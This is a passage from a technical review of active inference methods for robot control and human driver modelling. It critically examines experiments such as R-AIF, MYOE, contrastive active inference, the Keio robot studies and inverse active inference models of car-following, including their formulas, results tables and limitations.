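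The main comparison was with DreamerV3, a strong reinforcement learning agent that also trains on the imagined trajectories of a recurrent state-space model. Each agent trained from four random seeds, for 1 million steps on mountain car, 3 million on Meta-World and 5 million on robosuite. The table gives success rates over the last 100 training episodes for some tasks, with standard deviations across seeds where they are large.

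| Task | R-AIF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Open a door (robosuite) | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Lift a block (robosuite) | 0.4 ± 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Push an object | 0.6 ± 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Pull a lever | 1.0 | 0.7 ± 0.4 |
| Mountain car | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Kick a ball into a goal | 0.5 ± 0.2 | 0.3 ± 0.2 |
| Open a window | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Pick up and place an object | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Disassemble an object | 0.0 | 0.0 |

R-AIF's clearest success was on the robosuite door, which it opened reliably and no other agent learned to open. On six Meta-World tasks, R-AIF and DreamerV3 both reached a success rate of 1.0, though DreamerV3 earned slightly more reward on four of them. All the agents failed almost completely at pick-and-place and disassembly, so a few demonstrations were not enough for the hardest manipulation tasks.

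Some of R-AIF's leads come from a competing agent's single bad run. On a handle-pulling task, DreamerV3's average reward was −145, with a standard deviation of 194, against −42 for R-AIF. An episode without success scores −481, so three good runs and one that never succeeded would produce exactly these figures. The three good runs would have averaged about −34, better than R-AIF's average. R-AIF was more dependable on this task, but probably no better than a DreamerV3 agent that had learned to pull the handle.

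R-AIF also had a data advantage in the comparison. Nguyen and colleagues describe the expert episodes as collected for R-AIF, and they attribute DreamerV3's slow start on mountain car to having to wait for random exploration to produce successes. When success is rare, six or forty successful episodes help any agent a great deal. DreamerV3 could have stored them in its own memory and trained its world model on them.

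No experiment gave DreamerV3 the demonstrations or removed the preference model from R-AIF. The door result therefore shows that R-AIF works as a whole, but not how much of the gain comes from the learned preference. The demonstrations, the extra training on successful episodes and the actor refresh term could each explain part of it. The other two competitors, adapted from earlier deep active inference agents, don't help settle this, because they differ from R-AIF in many ways and failed on most tasks, including mountain car.

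### Preference regret

In *Optimizing Neurorobot Policy Under Limited Demonstration Data Through Preference Regret*, Nguyen, Song and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fairer by giving every competing method the same five demonstrations. Their system, MYOE ("master your own expertise"), also changes how the agent learns and uses its preferences.

MYOE has one memory and two latent states. The first state describes the present situation, and the second, the preferred state, describes what the situation would look like on a successful trajectory. The network that predicts the preferred state also receives a goal, which can be an instruction in words, an image of the desired outcome or a vector that the network learns.

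MYOE replaces R-AIF's graded ratings with a success mask, which is 1 for steps on a successful trajectory and 0 for all others. The mask multiplies two losses, one that trains the network to predict the next preferred state and one that pulls preferred states towards the states on successful trajectories. Failed episodes still train the world model, but they no longer push the preference away from any state. As in R-AIF, the preference keeps changing because it is learned from the agent's own successes as well as the expert's.

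A robot can often succeed in more than one way. If some episodes pass an obstacle on the left and others on the right, a network that predicts a single trajectory may predict a path between them. MYOE therefore predicts several preferred states and combines them with weights that depend on the goal. Nguyen and colleagues expect each component of this mixture to specialise in one type of trajectory.

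The combination is a weighted average, though, and the average of a left-hand and a right-hand route still leads into the obstacle unless one weight is close to 1. The weights also depend only on the goal, so they cannot change to favor the left-hand route once the robot has started down it. Another part of the training objective encourages a spread-out mixture, which may help the agent explore but does not help the mixture settle on one route.

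The preference enters the agent's reward through "preference regret". In decision theory, regret is the difference between the reward an agent could have earned and the reward it did earn. MYOE predicts a reward r_o for the state on the imagined trajectory and a reward r_p for the corresponding preferred state, and scores each step as

R = r_o − (r_p − r_o) + 0.0003 · H

where H is the entropy of the predicted state. The bracket is the preference regret. R-AIF's penalty on information gain is gone, and the small entropy bonus remains.

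Nguyen and colleagues support the formula with a short proof. The regret is positive and lowers the score if the preferred trajectory is expected to yield more reward than the agent's own, but it is negative and raises the score if the agent's own is expected to yield more, perhaps because the expert was poor. They conclude that the agent follows good preferences and departs from bad ones.

The proof is about the sign of the regret, but an agent chooses by comparing actions. Suppose the preferred state has a predicted reward of 0.8, and two actions lead to states with predicted rewards of 0.5 and 0.2. Without the entropy bonus, the first action scores 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and the second scores 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. If the preferred state's predicted reward were only 0.1, the scores would be 0.9 and 0.3. The first action scores 0.6 higher in both cases.

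This is because the score simplifies to 2r_o − r_p. In the paper's notation, the preferred trajectory depends on the goal and on the memory at the start of the imagined trajectory, not on the agent's imagined actions. Subtracting r_p therefore lowers every action's score by the same amount, so the scores differ only in 2r_o, twice the predicted reward. If an implementation did let the actions influence r_p, the agent could perversely raise its score by reaching situations in which the preference model predicted little reward.

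R-AIF's similarity term compares the states themselves, so two actions with the same predicted reward get different scores if one leads closer to the preferred state. This matters most when the agent is still far from the goal and a sparse reward offers no guidance.

The preferred state can still help MYOE because the policy network receives it as an input and can use it as a target. The policy's objective also includes an imitation term, −0.5 ‖a − a*‖, which penalises the distance between the agent's action a and the expert's action a*.

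### Five demonstrations per task

The simulated experiments covered 32 tasks, with 26 from Meta-World, four from a simulated kitchen and two from robosuite. All the agents had about 12 million parameters and trained for 1 million steps, with four runs each. Nguyen and colleagues made small errors more harmful than usual by adding noise to the robot's actions in the kitchen tasks and changing the goal in every episode in the other tasks.

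The strongest competitor was DreamerV3 with behaviour cloning added. MYOE had a higher success rate on 25 of the 32 tasks, though by no more than 0.02 on five of them, and both agents reached 1.00 on the other seven. Averaged over all the tasks, MYOE succeeded 88 per cent of the time and DreamerV3 with cloning 52 per cent. On 11 tasks, the success rate of DreamerV3 with cloning rounded to 0.00. MYOE scored 0.94 or more on five of those, including pressing a button behind a wall and unplugging a peg.

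This is better evidence than the R-AIF experiments provide, because access to demonstrations cannot explain the difference. Two competitors based on the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO did much worse, failing on nearly every task. One added behaviour cloning, and the other used adversarial imitation, which rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from the expert's.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether learning from an agent's own successes could explain MYOE's results. They trained three more agents by behaviour cloning, first on the expert's episodes and then also on the agents' own successful ones. None beat MYOE on any task, and only one matched it, on closing a drawer. Cloning successful episodes was therefore not enough to match MYOE across the tasks, although these agents also lacked its world model and the practice on imagined trajectories that the model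 allows.

MYOE did poorly on some tasks. Its success rate was 8 per cent at inserting a peg, 30 per cent at scoring in the ball-kicking task and 47 per cent at sweeping an object into a hole. It reached a target position 36 per cent of the time. R-AIF and plain DreamerV3 had both mastered that task in the 2024 experiments, but with three times as much training.

Further tests used two real robot arms. Each agent trained for only 125 episodes and received five demonstrations of ten steps, with deliberate flaws such as shaking the arm before picking up a block. MYOE picked up the block in 89 per cent of its final episodes, compared with 78 to 81 per cent for its competitors. On the other arm, MYOE reached a target position 34 per cent of the time, and PPO with behaviour cloning did so 29 per cent of the time. Both figures had a standard deviation of 11 points over four runs, so this second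 result does not show that either method is better.

The experiments did not compare MYOE with R-AIF, so they do not show whether regret improved on similarity. They also did not test MYOE with the preference regret, the mixture or the imitation term removed. This omission matters more, because the regret term seems unable to change which action scores best. MYOE clearly learned well from five demonstrations, but its success could owe more to the preferred state as an input to the policy, or to the way it combined imitation with a world model, than to preference regret.

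### When imagined states lose information

R-AIF and MYOE both train their policies on imagined states, so they depend on the world model to preserve the information the preference is based on. Kwon, Delavari and colleagues (2026), in *The Posterior-Prior Epistemic Gap*, found a case in which a world model did not preserve it. They built an active inference agent for CARLA, a driving simulator, and trained its world model, a recurrent state-space model, on expert driving. The preference was a mixture of five bell curves fitted to the latent states in the expert's recordings. The agent planned by imagining up to 15 steps ahead and favouring trajectories whose states had high probability under the preference.

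The driver followed its lane reasonably well, completing 81 per cent of a curving route on average. It avoided all 28 obstacles it met when hand-written rules used exact obstacle positions supplied by the simulator, but none without this help.

The preference was part of the problem. Kwon and colleagues fitted it to driving without obstacles, expecting it to give states with an obstacle ahead a low probability. Instead, the log-probability of these states was on average 24.6 higher than that of clear ones, so the driver in effect preferred obstacles. They then tried a contrastive preference, which lowered the score of states that resembled examples with obstacles. This ranked clear states above those with obstacles, but the driver still hit everything.

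They traced the remaining failure to the imagined trajectories. A detector trained to recognise obstacles from latent states scored 0.85 on states that the encoder had computed from real images, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On imagined states, it scored 0.79 after one step and 0.71 after 15. The latent state contained the information when the driver began to plan, but much of it was lost over later steps. Disagreement between several prediction networks, which R-AIF uses to estimate information gain, scored only 0.52 as an obstacle detector, because the networks' predictions remained similar even as they lost information about the obstacle.

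This result came from a single trained model, and part of the drop may have occurred because the detector had never trained on imagined states. R-AIF and MYOE are also less vulnerable to this problem when they act, since their policy networks choose every action from a state just updated with the latest camera image. They are more vulnerable during training. If the world model stops representing a small object partway through an imagined trajectory, the imagined state can match the preferred one even though the object is in the wrong place, and R-AIF will reward the policy for the match. Nguyen and colleagues suspect a related weakness in the ball-kicking task, where the objects cover so few pixels that MYOE may fail to extract the information it needs from the images.

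## Robot controllers that learn how to act from demonstrations

A world model that learns by reconstructing camera images can get almost every pixel right and still leave out a small object. In *Contrastive Active Inference*, Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt (2021) proposed a way to train the model without reconstructing images, and to use one image of the goal as the agent's preference. Their agents learned from experience they collected themselves, without an expert. Researchers at Keio University later added human demonstrations, from which a robot learns how its surroundings respond and which movements are worth considering. In their two most recent systems, a person supplies the goal as an image, so the robot does not have to infer what the expert wanted.

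### Matching images to states

From the reconstruction term in the variational free energy, E[log p(o|s)], Mazzaglia and colleagues subtract log p(o), the log-probability of the image itself, which does not depend on the latent state s. The average of what remains is the mutual information between states and images, or how much a state reveals about which image it came from. A network can estimate a lower bound on this without drawing a single pixel:

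I ≥ E[log (exp f(o, s) / ((1/K) Σ_j exp f(o_j, s)))]

Here f(o, s) is a learned score for how well an image fits a state, and the sum runs over K images, only one of which belongs to the state. If there are four images, and the right one scores 3 while the others score 0, the bound is 1.25, close to its maximum of log 4, or 1.39. If all four score the same, the bound is zero. Training therefore favours features that distinguish one moment from another, even if they cover few pixels.

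The same score replaces the pragmatic value. The contrastive agent calculates how well the goal image fits an imagined state, compared with how well other images fit it. A conventional agent would generate the image it expects to see and compare it with the goal image pixel by pixel. That comparison can mislead, because the view of a closed door looks nothing like the room behind it, although the room is one action away. The derived objective contains only this score and a bonus for varied actions, with no term for information gain.

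In a simulated task where a two-jointed arm has to touch a target, the contrastive agent reached stable high rewards sooner than Dreamer, the predecessor of DreamerV3, which received the environment's reward. An active inference agent that compared pixels failed in every run. It scored a completely different pose at 0.98, against 1.00 for the goal pose, because the arm covers so little of the picture. The contrastive agent succeeded when videos played in the background, even though the goal image still showed the original plain background. Its image-matching network needed 13.8 times fewer arithmetic operations than the network that redrew images.

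Mazzaglia and colleagues used a single goal image, so they fixed the target's position in the arm tasks to keep the image correct in every episode. They also warn that an agent that has never seen the goal may settle for the most similar state it has seen, so the quality of its experience matters a great deal. Demonstrations are one source of better experience.

### Adding human demonstrations

In *Real-World Robot Control Based on Contrastive Deep Active Inference With Demonstrations*, Fujii, Isomura and Murata (2024) applied the contrastive objective to a real robot that reached for objects using camera images. People operated the robot remotely to provide training data, as Murata reported in *脳の計算原理とプレイデータに基づく実世界ロボット学習*, an annual report to the Japan Science and Technology Agency. The world model trains first. An action model then learns to imitate the demonstrations and lower the EFE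 at the same time, with a third network estimating the EFE.

The robot succeeded in about 96 per cent of attempts, compared with about 71 per cent for the best of the other methods. The tests included surroundings that were not in the training data. Selecting actions by their estimated EFE improved performance further. The contrastive objective works with any preferred image, such as a separate photograph or the last frame of a demonstration. If the last frame were used, the demonstrations would provide the robot's goal as well as show it how to act.

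Contrastive training can also be combined with redrawing. *Deep Active Inference for Real-World Robotic Systems* (Murata, 2026) describes experiments that used both. The rationale was that redrawing captures large structures such as the background, while contrastive training captures small objects. On two simulated tasks, the best mixture gave the contrastive term 999 times the weight of the redrawing term.

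### Planning with 64 movements

Fujii and Murata (2025), in *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, moved on to a robot arm that handles two coloured balls, a dish, a pan and a pot with a lid. Operators demonstrated sequences of two movements, drawn from eight kinds such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan. They recorded each valid sequence five times. Scenes with one ball had 36 valid sequences and scenes with both had 72, which makes at least 540 demonstrations of 20 seconds each, or three hours of data.

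Three networks learn from these recordings. The world model has a slowly changing state, meant for facts such as where the balls are, and a fast-changing one for momentary detail. The action model compresses a 50-step movement into one of 64 codes, which Fujii and Murata call abstract actions. The abstract world model predicts, in a single step, the slow state at the end of each coded movement. The robot can then predict the outcomes of all 64 abstract actions, calculate the EFE of each, and carry out the movement with the lowest. Evaluating all 64 takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds when the world model predicts each movement step by step.

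The preference is a Gaussian centred on a goal image that a person supplies:

log P̃(o) = −γ(o − o_goal)² + constant, with γ = 1/2σ²

In 164 trials, the robot put the right object in the right place 71 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 51 per cent with a world model that had only one timescale, and to 37 per cent without the abstract world model. A competing method, a diffusion policy, succeeded 24 per cent of the time. This type of network generates actions by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It also received a goal image, but it produced movements without predicting their results.

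That large lead nearly vanished on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark, where the averages were 37.5 and 34.8 per cent. The active inference system was far better at opening and closing a drawer, but it never switched a light bulb on or off, which the diffusion policy did 53 per cent of the time. The preference is based on comparing whole images pixel by pixel, so a small bulb may barely affect it, though Fujii and Murata did not test this explanation.

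Most failures with the real robot came from wrong predictions. In one case only a blue ball was on the table, but the model predicted that moving a ball from the pot to the pan would produce a red one. No operator had demonstrated that movement with an empty pot, so in the training data it always ended with a ball in the pan. Competent people rarely attempt pointless actions, so a model that learns only from their behaviour gets little evidence about what happens when an action is pointless.

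Li, Jafari and Matta (2026), in *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control*, addressed this gap by recording actions other than the demonstrated ones. Their simulated task was to push a ball uphill around an obstacle on a board with three possible sideways tilts. An automatic controller supplied 216 successful episodes. The researchers then returned the simulator to moments within those episodes and tried different actions, which gave 65,195 short recordings, some with unsafe outcomes. One network learned to propose actions and to predict the results of actions it was given, while the researchers specified the goal and the costs by hand.

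A diffusion model, the best of four network types, completed the task in 81 of 90 episodes. In that test it received the true tilt and executed its first proposal without using EFE to compare alternatives. The result therefore shows that the model had learned to act, but is not evidence about the epistemic term.

### Preference precision

The preference precision γ in Fujii and Murata's preference determines how much a mismatch with the goal image counts against an action, relative to the information the action would provide. Unlike the precision ζ in the softmax rule, γ can change which action has the lowest EFE.

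Fujii and Murata demonstrated this with the blue ball in the pan and the lid on the pot, so that the robot could not see whether the pot held a red ball. The goal was to have the blue ball on the dish. They calculated the EFE of two abstract actions, moving the ball and opening the lid, at two settings of γ. If the underlying predictions were the same both times, the published figures also reveal the two components, shown in the first two rows:

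| | Move the ball | Open the lid |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic value | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Squared distance from goal image | 421 | 1,450 |
| EFE at γ = 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 |
| EFE at γ = 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 |

The robot moves the ball at the high setting of γ, because the mismatch with the goal image outweighs everything else, but looks in the pot at the low setting, where the mismatch has little effect. The choice switches at a γ of about 0.0015. Similarly, doubling the rewards in the lamp example made the agent give up the informative button.

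Opening the lid did not help the robot reach its goal in this test, because the robot could already see the blue ball. The experiment shows that the epistemic term can produce exploration, but not that exploration makes the robot more successful. Fujii and Murata acknowledge this limitation, and also that they set γ by hand. Li and colleagues put the adjustable weight on information gain instead, so raising their weight shifts the balance between the two terms in the same direction as lowering γ.

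### Finding the way around a room

In a second 2025 study, *Deep Active Inference with Diffusion Policy and Multiple Timescale World Model*, Yokozawa, Fujii and colleagues did measure whether exploration helps. They programmed a TurtleBot 4, a commercial wheeled robot, to find the place shown in a goal image. Rows of identical black chairs made many positions in the room look alike. The training data were 100 minutes of driving by a human operator, who roamed the room to cover it evenly, without heading for a particular place.

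From these recordings, a diffusion policy learned which movements are plausible given the last two camera images. At each decision it proposes eight movements, a world model with slow and fast states imagines where each would lead, and the robot begins the one with the lowest EFE. The distance from the goal is measured by a separate network, trained so that images from nearby places get similar descriptions. Yokozawa and colleagues describe the scheme as an approximation of

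P(a|o) ∝ P₀(a|o) exp(−EFE(a))

where P₀ is the diffusion policy. The demonstrations enter through P₀ and the world model, and the goal enters only through EFE.

They also varied the preference precision during each run. It starts at 0.09, reaches 1.54 after ten decisions and 2.99 after twenty, so the robot begins by looking around and later concentrates on the goal. Half of the 36 trials began with the robot facing the ambiguous chairs, and half with a view it could easily recognise. The table gives success rates in per cent:

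| | Ambiguous start | Recognisable start |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 78 | 72 |
| No epistemic term | 28 | 78 |
| World model with one timescale | 61 | 67 |
| Simple Gaussian policy | 44 | 28 |
| FlowNav | 50 | 50 |
| NoMaD | 6 | 11 |

In the 18 ambiguous trials, the robot succeeded 14 times with the epistemic term and 5 times without it. Without the term, it largely stayed where it was, since no movement clearly brought it closer to a goal it could not locate. This is much better evidence for the term than the fully observed control tasks of Shin and colleagues could provide. When the robot started from a recognisable position, the term brought no benefit, and the full system had one fewer success and more collisions than the version without it (0.83 per trial against 0.33). One likely reason is that the precision follows a fixed schedule, so the robot explores at the beginning whether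 or not it is lost. Yokozawa and colleagues describe this schedule as heuristic and regard adjusting the precision automatically as an open problem.

FlowNav and NoMaD are published navigation policies that were trained elsewhere. In every trial, they were given maps made from expert runs. Yokozawa and colleagues' full system did not need these maps, but its world model had learned from the test room. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which method is better in general. When the researchers added unfamiliar stools to the room, their own system's success rate fell to 37.5 per cent.

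The movements learned from the operator mattered at least as much as the epistemic term. A search that used the same EFE but built movements from scratch failed in all nine trials, even though all of them had recognisable starts. But the robot can choose only among the movements the diffusion policy proposes. If the operator made a certain turn 5 per cent of the time in some situation, and the policy reproduced that frequency, the turn would appear among eight proposals only about a third of the time. Yokozawa and colleagues found that after a bad move the policy sometimes proposed typical driving when the robot needed a way to recover. An operator's habits, including any preference for keeping well away from furniture, can therefore influence the robot even though nobody has tried to infer them.

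### The cost of supplying the goal

When the goal is supplied separately, a robot can learn from recordings that reveal no goal. The navigation robot used roaming data to reach whatever place its user chose, with no further training. If Shin and colleagues' preference network had trained on the same data, it would have learned to prefer roaming. Because the user supplied the navigation robot's goal, there was also no risk of mistaking an operator's detour or clumsy turn for something the operator wanted.

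Someone has to provide the image, however, which Nguyen and colleagues consider impractical for robots whose goals vary between episodes. An image also specifies too much. A user who only wants the blue ball on the dish must supply a picture that shows the lid and the red ball somewhere, and a preference over pixels penalises the robot if it leaves them anywhere else. The picture also shows only the result, so any damage the robot did outside the camera's view would not affect its score.

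*Active inference* can also be used to infer what the user wants. *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm* (2026) proposes a program that sits between a person and a robot arm and treats the person's input as evidence about their preferences, not as a direct command. The arm then pursues the inferred objective. The user no longer needs a picture of the goal, but the program can infer the wrong objective from what the user does.

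## Fitting preferences and beliefs together: models of human drivers

Inferring what people want from what they do requires some assumption about what they believe. In two studies of highway driving, researchers at Texas A&M University, the University of Wisconsin and the University of Leeds, with advice from the self-driving car company Waymo, tried to infer drivers' beliefs as well as their preferences. They treated the driver as an active inference agent and searched for the world model and prior preference that together best explained the recorded driving. Engineers could use a good model of this kind to simulate other road users when testing automated vehicles.

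The first study, *World Model Learning From Demonstrations With Active Inference* (Wei, Garcia and colleagues, 2023), models both steering and speed. It was presented at a workshop in September 2022. The second, *Learning an Active Inference Model of Driver Perception and Control* (Wei, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), covers only speed control behind another car. It first appeared as a preprint in 2023.

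### From recorded driving to a likelihood

Each recording is a sequence of observations and actions, because this method, unlike Shin and colleagues' preference network, requires data on what the driver did. The parameters θ₁ define the driver's world model, P(s′|s, a) and P(o|s), which has a few dozen hidden states, and the parameters θ₂ define the preference P̃(s) over those states. The states have no meaning before training, but one might come to represent "close behind a slowing car" because that helps to explain the driver's actions.

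For any given parameters, the calculation starts by updating the driver's belief b after every action and observation:

b′(s′) ∝ P(o′|s′) Σ_s P(s′|s, a) b(s)

Next comes the expected free energy of each action in each state, with risk measured over hidden states:

EFE(s, a) = KL(P(s′|s, a) ‖ P̃(s′)) + E[H(P(o′|s′))]

The driver also cares about what happens later. Wei and colleagues assume that deliberate choice takes effort, and they measure the effort by how far the driver's policy departs from choosing at random. The long-run cost of an action is then

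G(s, a) = EFE(s, a) + E[V(s′)], with V(s) = −log Σ_a exp(−G(s, a))

V is a "soft" minimum, close to the cost of the best action when one action is clearly best and lower when several are about equally good. Since the driver is never certain of the state, the model also needs the cost of each action given a belief. It uses a standard shortcut called QMDP, which assumes the state will become fully visible at the next step. The cost of an action is then its average over the possible states, weighted by the driver's belief: G(b, a) = Σ_s b(s) G(s, a).

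A softmax with a precision of 1 turns these costs into probabilities, and the log-likelihood adds up the log-probabilities of the actions the driver really took:

π(a|b) ∝ exp(−G(b, a)), log L(θ) = Σ_t log π(a_t|b_t)

Suppose a driver thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the car in front is braking. Keeping the same speed has a penalty of 4 if that car is braking and 0 if it is not, while easing off has a penalty of 1 in either case. The average penalty is 2 for keeping speed and 1 for easing off, so the model gives easing off a probability of 73 per cent. If the recorded driver eased off, this moment adds log 0.73, or −0.31, to the log-likelihood.

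Fitting is a nested loop. The outer step adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the recorded actions more probable. That changes the costs, so the inner step solves the recursion for G again before the next update. This takes little compute because there are so few states. The car-following model has 20 states and 15 actions, so the inner step recomputes 300 long-run costs for each of the 30 time steps the model plans ahead.

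However, QMDP gives the driver no reason to gather information, such as by checking a mirror, because it assumes the driver will know the state exactly after one step, a tenth of a second later. The ambiguity term remains, but it only adds a fixed penalty to states with noisy observations. Wei and colleagues consider this limitation acceptable for car-following because the fitted driver was almost always nearly certain of the state.

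The printed formulas could mislead anyone reimplementing the method. The main text of both papers defines risk using the driver's belief after the next observation. On average this exceeds the usual risk by the expected information gain, so it would penalize the driver for learning. The appendix of the car-following paper uses the predicted state instead, as in the formula above, but leaves out the minus sign that turns expected free energy into a reward.

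### Cars that left the lane

The 2022 study used a drone recording, from the public INTERACTION dataset, of a highway in China with curves and merging lanes. Wei and colleagues extracted 1,027 trajectories in which one car followed another, lasting 13 seconds on average, and kept 15 per cent for testing. Their model had 30 hidden states and 60 actions. Each action was a bell curve over forward and sideways acceleration. Training fitted these curves along with the rest of the model, so the model could learn its own set of gentle and hard manoeuvres.

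The simulated driver observed its own speed, the distance and relative speed of the car ahead, and "looming", the rate at which that car's visual angle grows divided by the angle itself. Looming is roughly the closing speed divided by the gap. In the standard version, the driver tracked its position on the road using a two-point model from steering research, in which drivers steer by a near point and a far point. The near point was the centre of the lane 30 metres ahead, and the far point was the car ahead. Other versions used the distances to the lane's two edges.

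On the test recordings, the active inference models mispredicted the driver's acceleration by 0.11 to 0.14 m/s² on average. The best behaviour cloning network was off by 0.08, but a second cloning network, which received the two-point features, was off by 0.135, within the range of the active inference models. The choice of features therefore mattered about as much as the choice of method.

Predicting the next action is easier than driving, because in a prediction test the recorded driver keeps correcting the car. A steady acceleration error of 0.11 m/s² would move a car about 9 metres in 13 seconds. Wei and colleagues therefore also let the models drive in a simulator that replayed the lead car's movements, using 15 test scenarios and three training runs per model. On average, the simulated cars finished 13 metres from where the real ones had, and stayed 1.37 metres from the centre of the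 lane. None hit the car ahead, but some drifted out of their lane and never corrected, finishing up to 100 metres from where the real car had and up to 15 metres from the lane centre.

To find out why, Wei and colleagues sorted a fitted model's states from most to least desirable and examined the predicted transitions between them. The states fell into two groups, and the model predicted almost no transitions from the undesirable group to the desirable one. Expected free energy rose sharply when a car left its lane, so the model did rate the situation as bad, but it had learned dynamics in which no action would help. If every action is predicted to lead to the same bad states, every action has the same expected free energy, and the softmax makes steering back no more likely than any other action.

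These predictions were wrong, but the training data contained little that could correct them. Competent drivers are rarely halfway out of their lane, and the likelihood only scores actions in recorded situations, so it does not penalize a false belief about what steering does there. Wei and colleagues compare the problem to reinforcement learning agents that exploit errors in their world models. Li and colleagues remedied it in their simulator by trying out other actions, which is hardly possible with real drivers on a public highway.

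In the fitted model, the less desirable a state was, the more widely its observations varied, at least for the distance to the car ahead. Noisy observations raise the ambiguity term, and Wei and colleagues concluded that this noise did more to make a state undesirable than the preference did. Looking only at P̃ would therefore give a misleading idea of what the driver was avoiding.

Models with the two-point features left the lane noticeably less than the others but predicted actions no better. As a second remedy, Wei and colleagues tried rewarding the model for predicting observations accurately, with a weight of 0.01. This made its action predictions worse and had no noticeable effect on its driving.

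### Short gaps with two explanations

The 2023 version of the car-following paper describes a deeper problem that more data of the same kind would not have removed. The parameters are unidentifiable, because infinitely many combinations of beliefs and preferences may give the recorded actions the same likelihood. The paper's example is headway, the gap to the car in front. A driver who follows closely without braking may want a small gap, or may want a larger one and believe that the gap is about to grow.

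In the earlier braking example, a second driver might believe there is only a 20 per cent probability that the car in front is braking, but have preferences that set the penalty for keeping speed in that case at 10 instead of 4. The average penalty for keeping speed is still 2, so this driver also eases off 73 per cent of the time, and no number of recorded decisions at that moment could tell the two drivers apart.

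The remedy was a prior distribution over the world model's parameters, which favours drivers who predict their observations well. In practice, it adds a second term to what the training maximises:

Σ_t [log π(a_t|b_t) + λ log P(o_t|h_t)]

where h_t stands for the observations and actions before time t, and λ sets how accurate the driver's model should be. Suppose that the car in front really does brake half the time in this situation, and that the driver then sees whether it did. The first driver's belief earns an average of −0.69 per observation and the second driver's −0.92. With λ = 1, the value the study used, the first explanation is ahead by 22 after a hundred observations, which makes it billions of times more probable.

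The prior resolves the ambiguity by assuming that drivers' beliefs are likely to be accurate. If real drivers underestimated the risk of braking, the method would still attribute accurate beliefs to them and would understate how much they dislike being too close. The published version states that the method applies only to people who have reasonably accurate models of their surroundings and whose preferences do not depend on how they perceive those surroundings. Part of the attraction of active inference in the 2022 study was that it could explain human behaviour as sensible decisions based on a faulty model, and a strong prior on accuracy leaves less room for such explanations.

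The 2023 version added a penalty on the variance of the observations. Without this penalty, the fit could again make a state look unwanted by making its observations noisy. Both additions are sensible, but the study provides little evidence of how much they helped. Wei and colleagues tried values of 0.2, 1 and 4 for λ and chose 1 as the best compromise between an accurate world model and accurate action predictions. A run with no prior would have been a better test of whether the prior serves its purpose.

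### Car-following against three other models

The second study used the same dataset, on a 175-metre stretch of seven-lane highway. Dense, stop-and-go traffic in one direction supplied 1,254 trajectories, of which 70 per cent were used for training. Another 290 trajectories, from sparser and faster traffic in the other direction, were used only for testing. The trajectories lasted 14 seconds on average. The model observed only headway, relative speed and looming. Wei and colleagues withheld the driver's own speed because a model can use past speeds to extrapolate the current acceleration without learning how the driver responds to traffic.

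One of the three competitors was the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that most traffic simulators use:

acceleration = a_max [1 − (v/v*)⁴ − (d*/d)²]

Here v is the car's speed and d its headway. The car accelerates towards a desired speed v*, and brakes as the headway shrinks towards a desired gap d*, which grows with the car's speed and with how fast it is closing in. The other two were behaviour cloning networks, one that saw only the current observation and one with a memory. Wei and colleagues trained every model from 15 random seeds. They ranked the models by their average error on the middle half of the test trajectories, leaving out the best and worst quarters. In the dense lanes, the results were as follows, with 1 as the best rank:

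| Model | Parameters | Rank at predicting actions | Rank at reproducing trajectories | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 7,670 | 1 | 2 | Varied widely between seeds |
| Cloning without memory | 4,125 | 4 | 1 | Some |
| Cloning with memory | 6,465 | 2 | 4 | Varied widely between seeds |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 6 | 3 | 3 | None |

The cloning network without memory drove most like the human drivers, even though it was the least accurate at predicting what they would do next. As in the first study, accuracy on recorded data was a poor guide to how a model behaves once its own errors affect the situations it faces. The differences in driving were not large, however, and the simulated cars were typically 1.8 to 2.8 metres from where the real ones had been, less than a car's length.

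In the sparse lanes, the active inference model and the two cloning networks predicted actions about equally well, and all three beat the Intelligent Driver Model. The cloning network without memory again reproduced the trajectories best, and the active inference model came second. None of the models had a collision there.

According to the introduction of the published paper, the active inference model outperforms models based on imitation learning. It did predict actions better in dense traffic, but the simpler cloning network drove best in both sets of lanes. The paper's conclusion, that the model did about as well as the alternatives and sometimes better, is closer to the results.

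The wins over the Intelligent Driver Model also warrant some caution. Its fitted maximum acceleration was 0.21 m/s². At that rate, a car starting from rest would take almost a minute to reach the fitted desired speed of 12.2 m/s (44 km/h). Wei and colleagues note that this acceleration is well below earlier estimates and that the model's poor performance may be specific to their data. The model's rank also depended on the scoring. At predicting actions in dense traffic, it came last in the 2023 version of the paper, which added random noise to its predictions, and third in the published version, which removed the noise.

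The worst results matter most for a driver, but ranking models on the middle half of their results, a recognised way to compare noisy learning methods, leaves them out. When the average included every trajectory, the position errors of the active inference model and the cloning network with memory each rose by about a metre, though the ranking stayed the same. The worst active inference run was then about as bad as the worst run of that network.

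### The learned preference

An advantage of the active inference model is that a researcher can look up what the fitted driver wants. The preference is over hidden states, but the observation model translates it into things a driver can see:

P̃(o) = Σ_s P̃(s) P(o|s)

This distribution peaked at a headway of 18 metres, with no difference in speed between the two cars and no looming. (The last two conditions are nearly the same, because a constant gap produces no looming.) Wei and colleagues point out that this agrees with a theory in traffic psychology that drivers seek situations where the risk of a crash is manageable and not increasing.

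The preferred gap of 18 metres is only a rough figure because it averages over whatever speeds the traffic allowed. That gap gives a driver 3.6 seconds at 5 m/s, but only 1.2 seconds at 15 m/s, before reaching the spot where the car in front is now. Most people would want a larger gap at the higher speed, and the Intelligent Driver Model's desired gap grows accordingly. The active inference model could not learn this because its own speed was not among its observations.

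The published preference is also an average over drivers. Where the model predicted actions worst, it gave one state nearly all the probability but split the probability between different actions, probably because drivers in the same situation had done different things. The preference also comes from the best of the 15 training runs. Since different preferences can fit the same behaviour, comparing all 15 would have shown whether the prior led the runs to the same answer. If half of them had settled on a gap of 10 metres with equally good predictions, the published gap of 18 metres would be weak evidence of what the drivers preferred.

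### Crashes and a replacement world model

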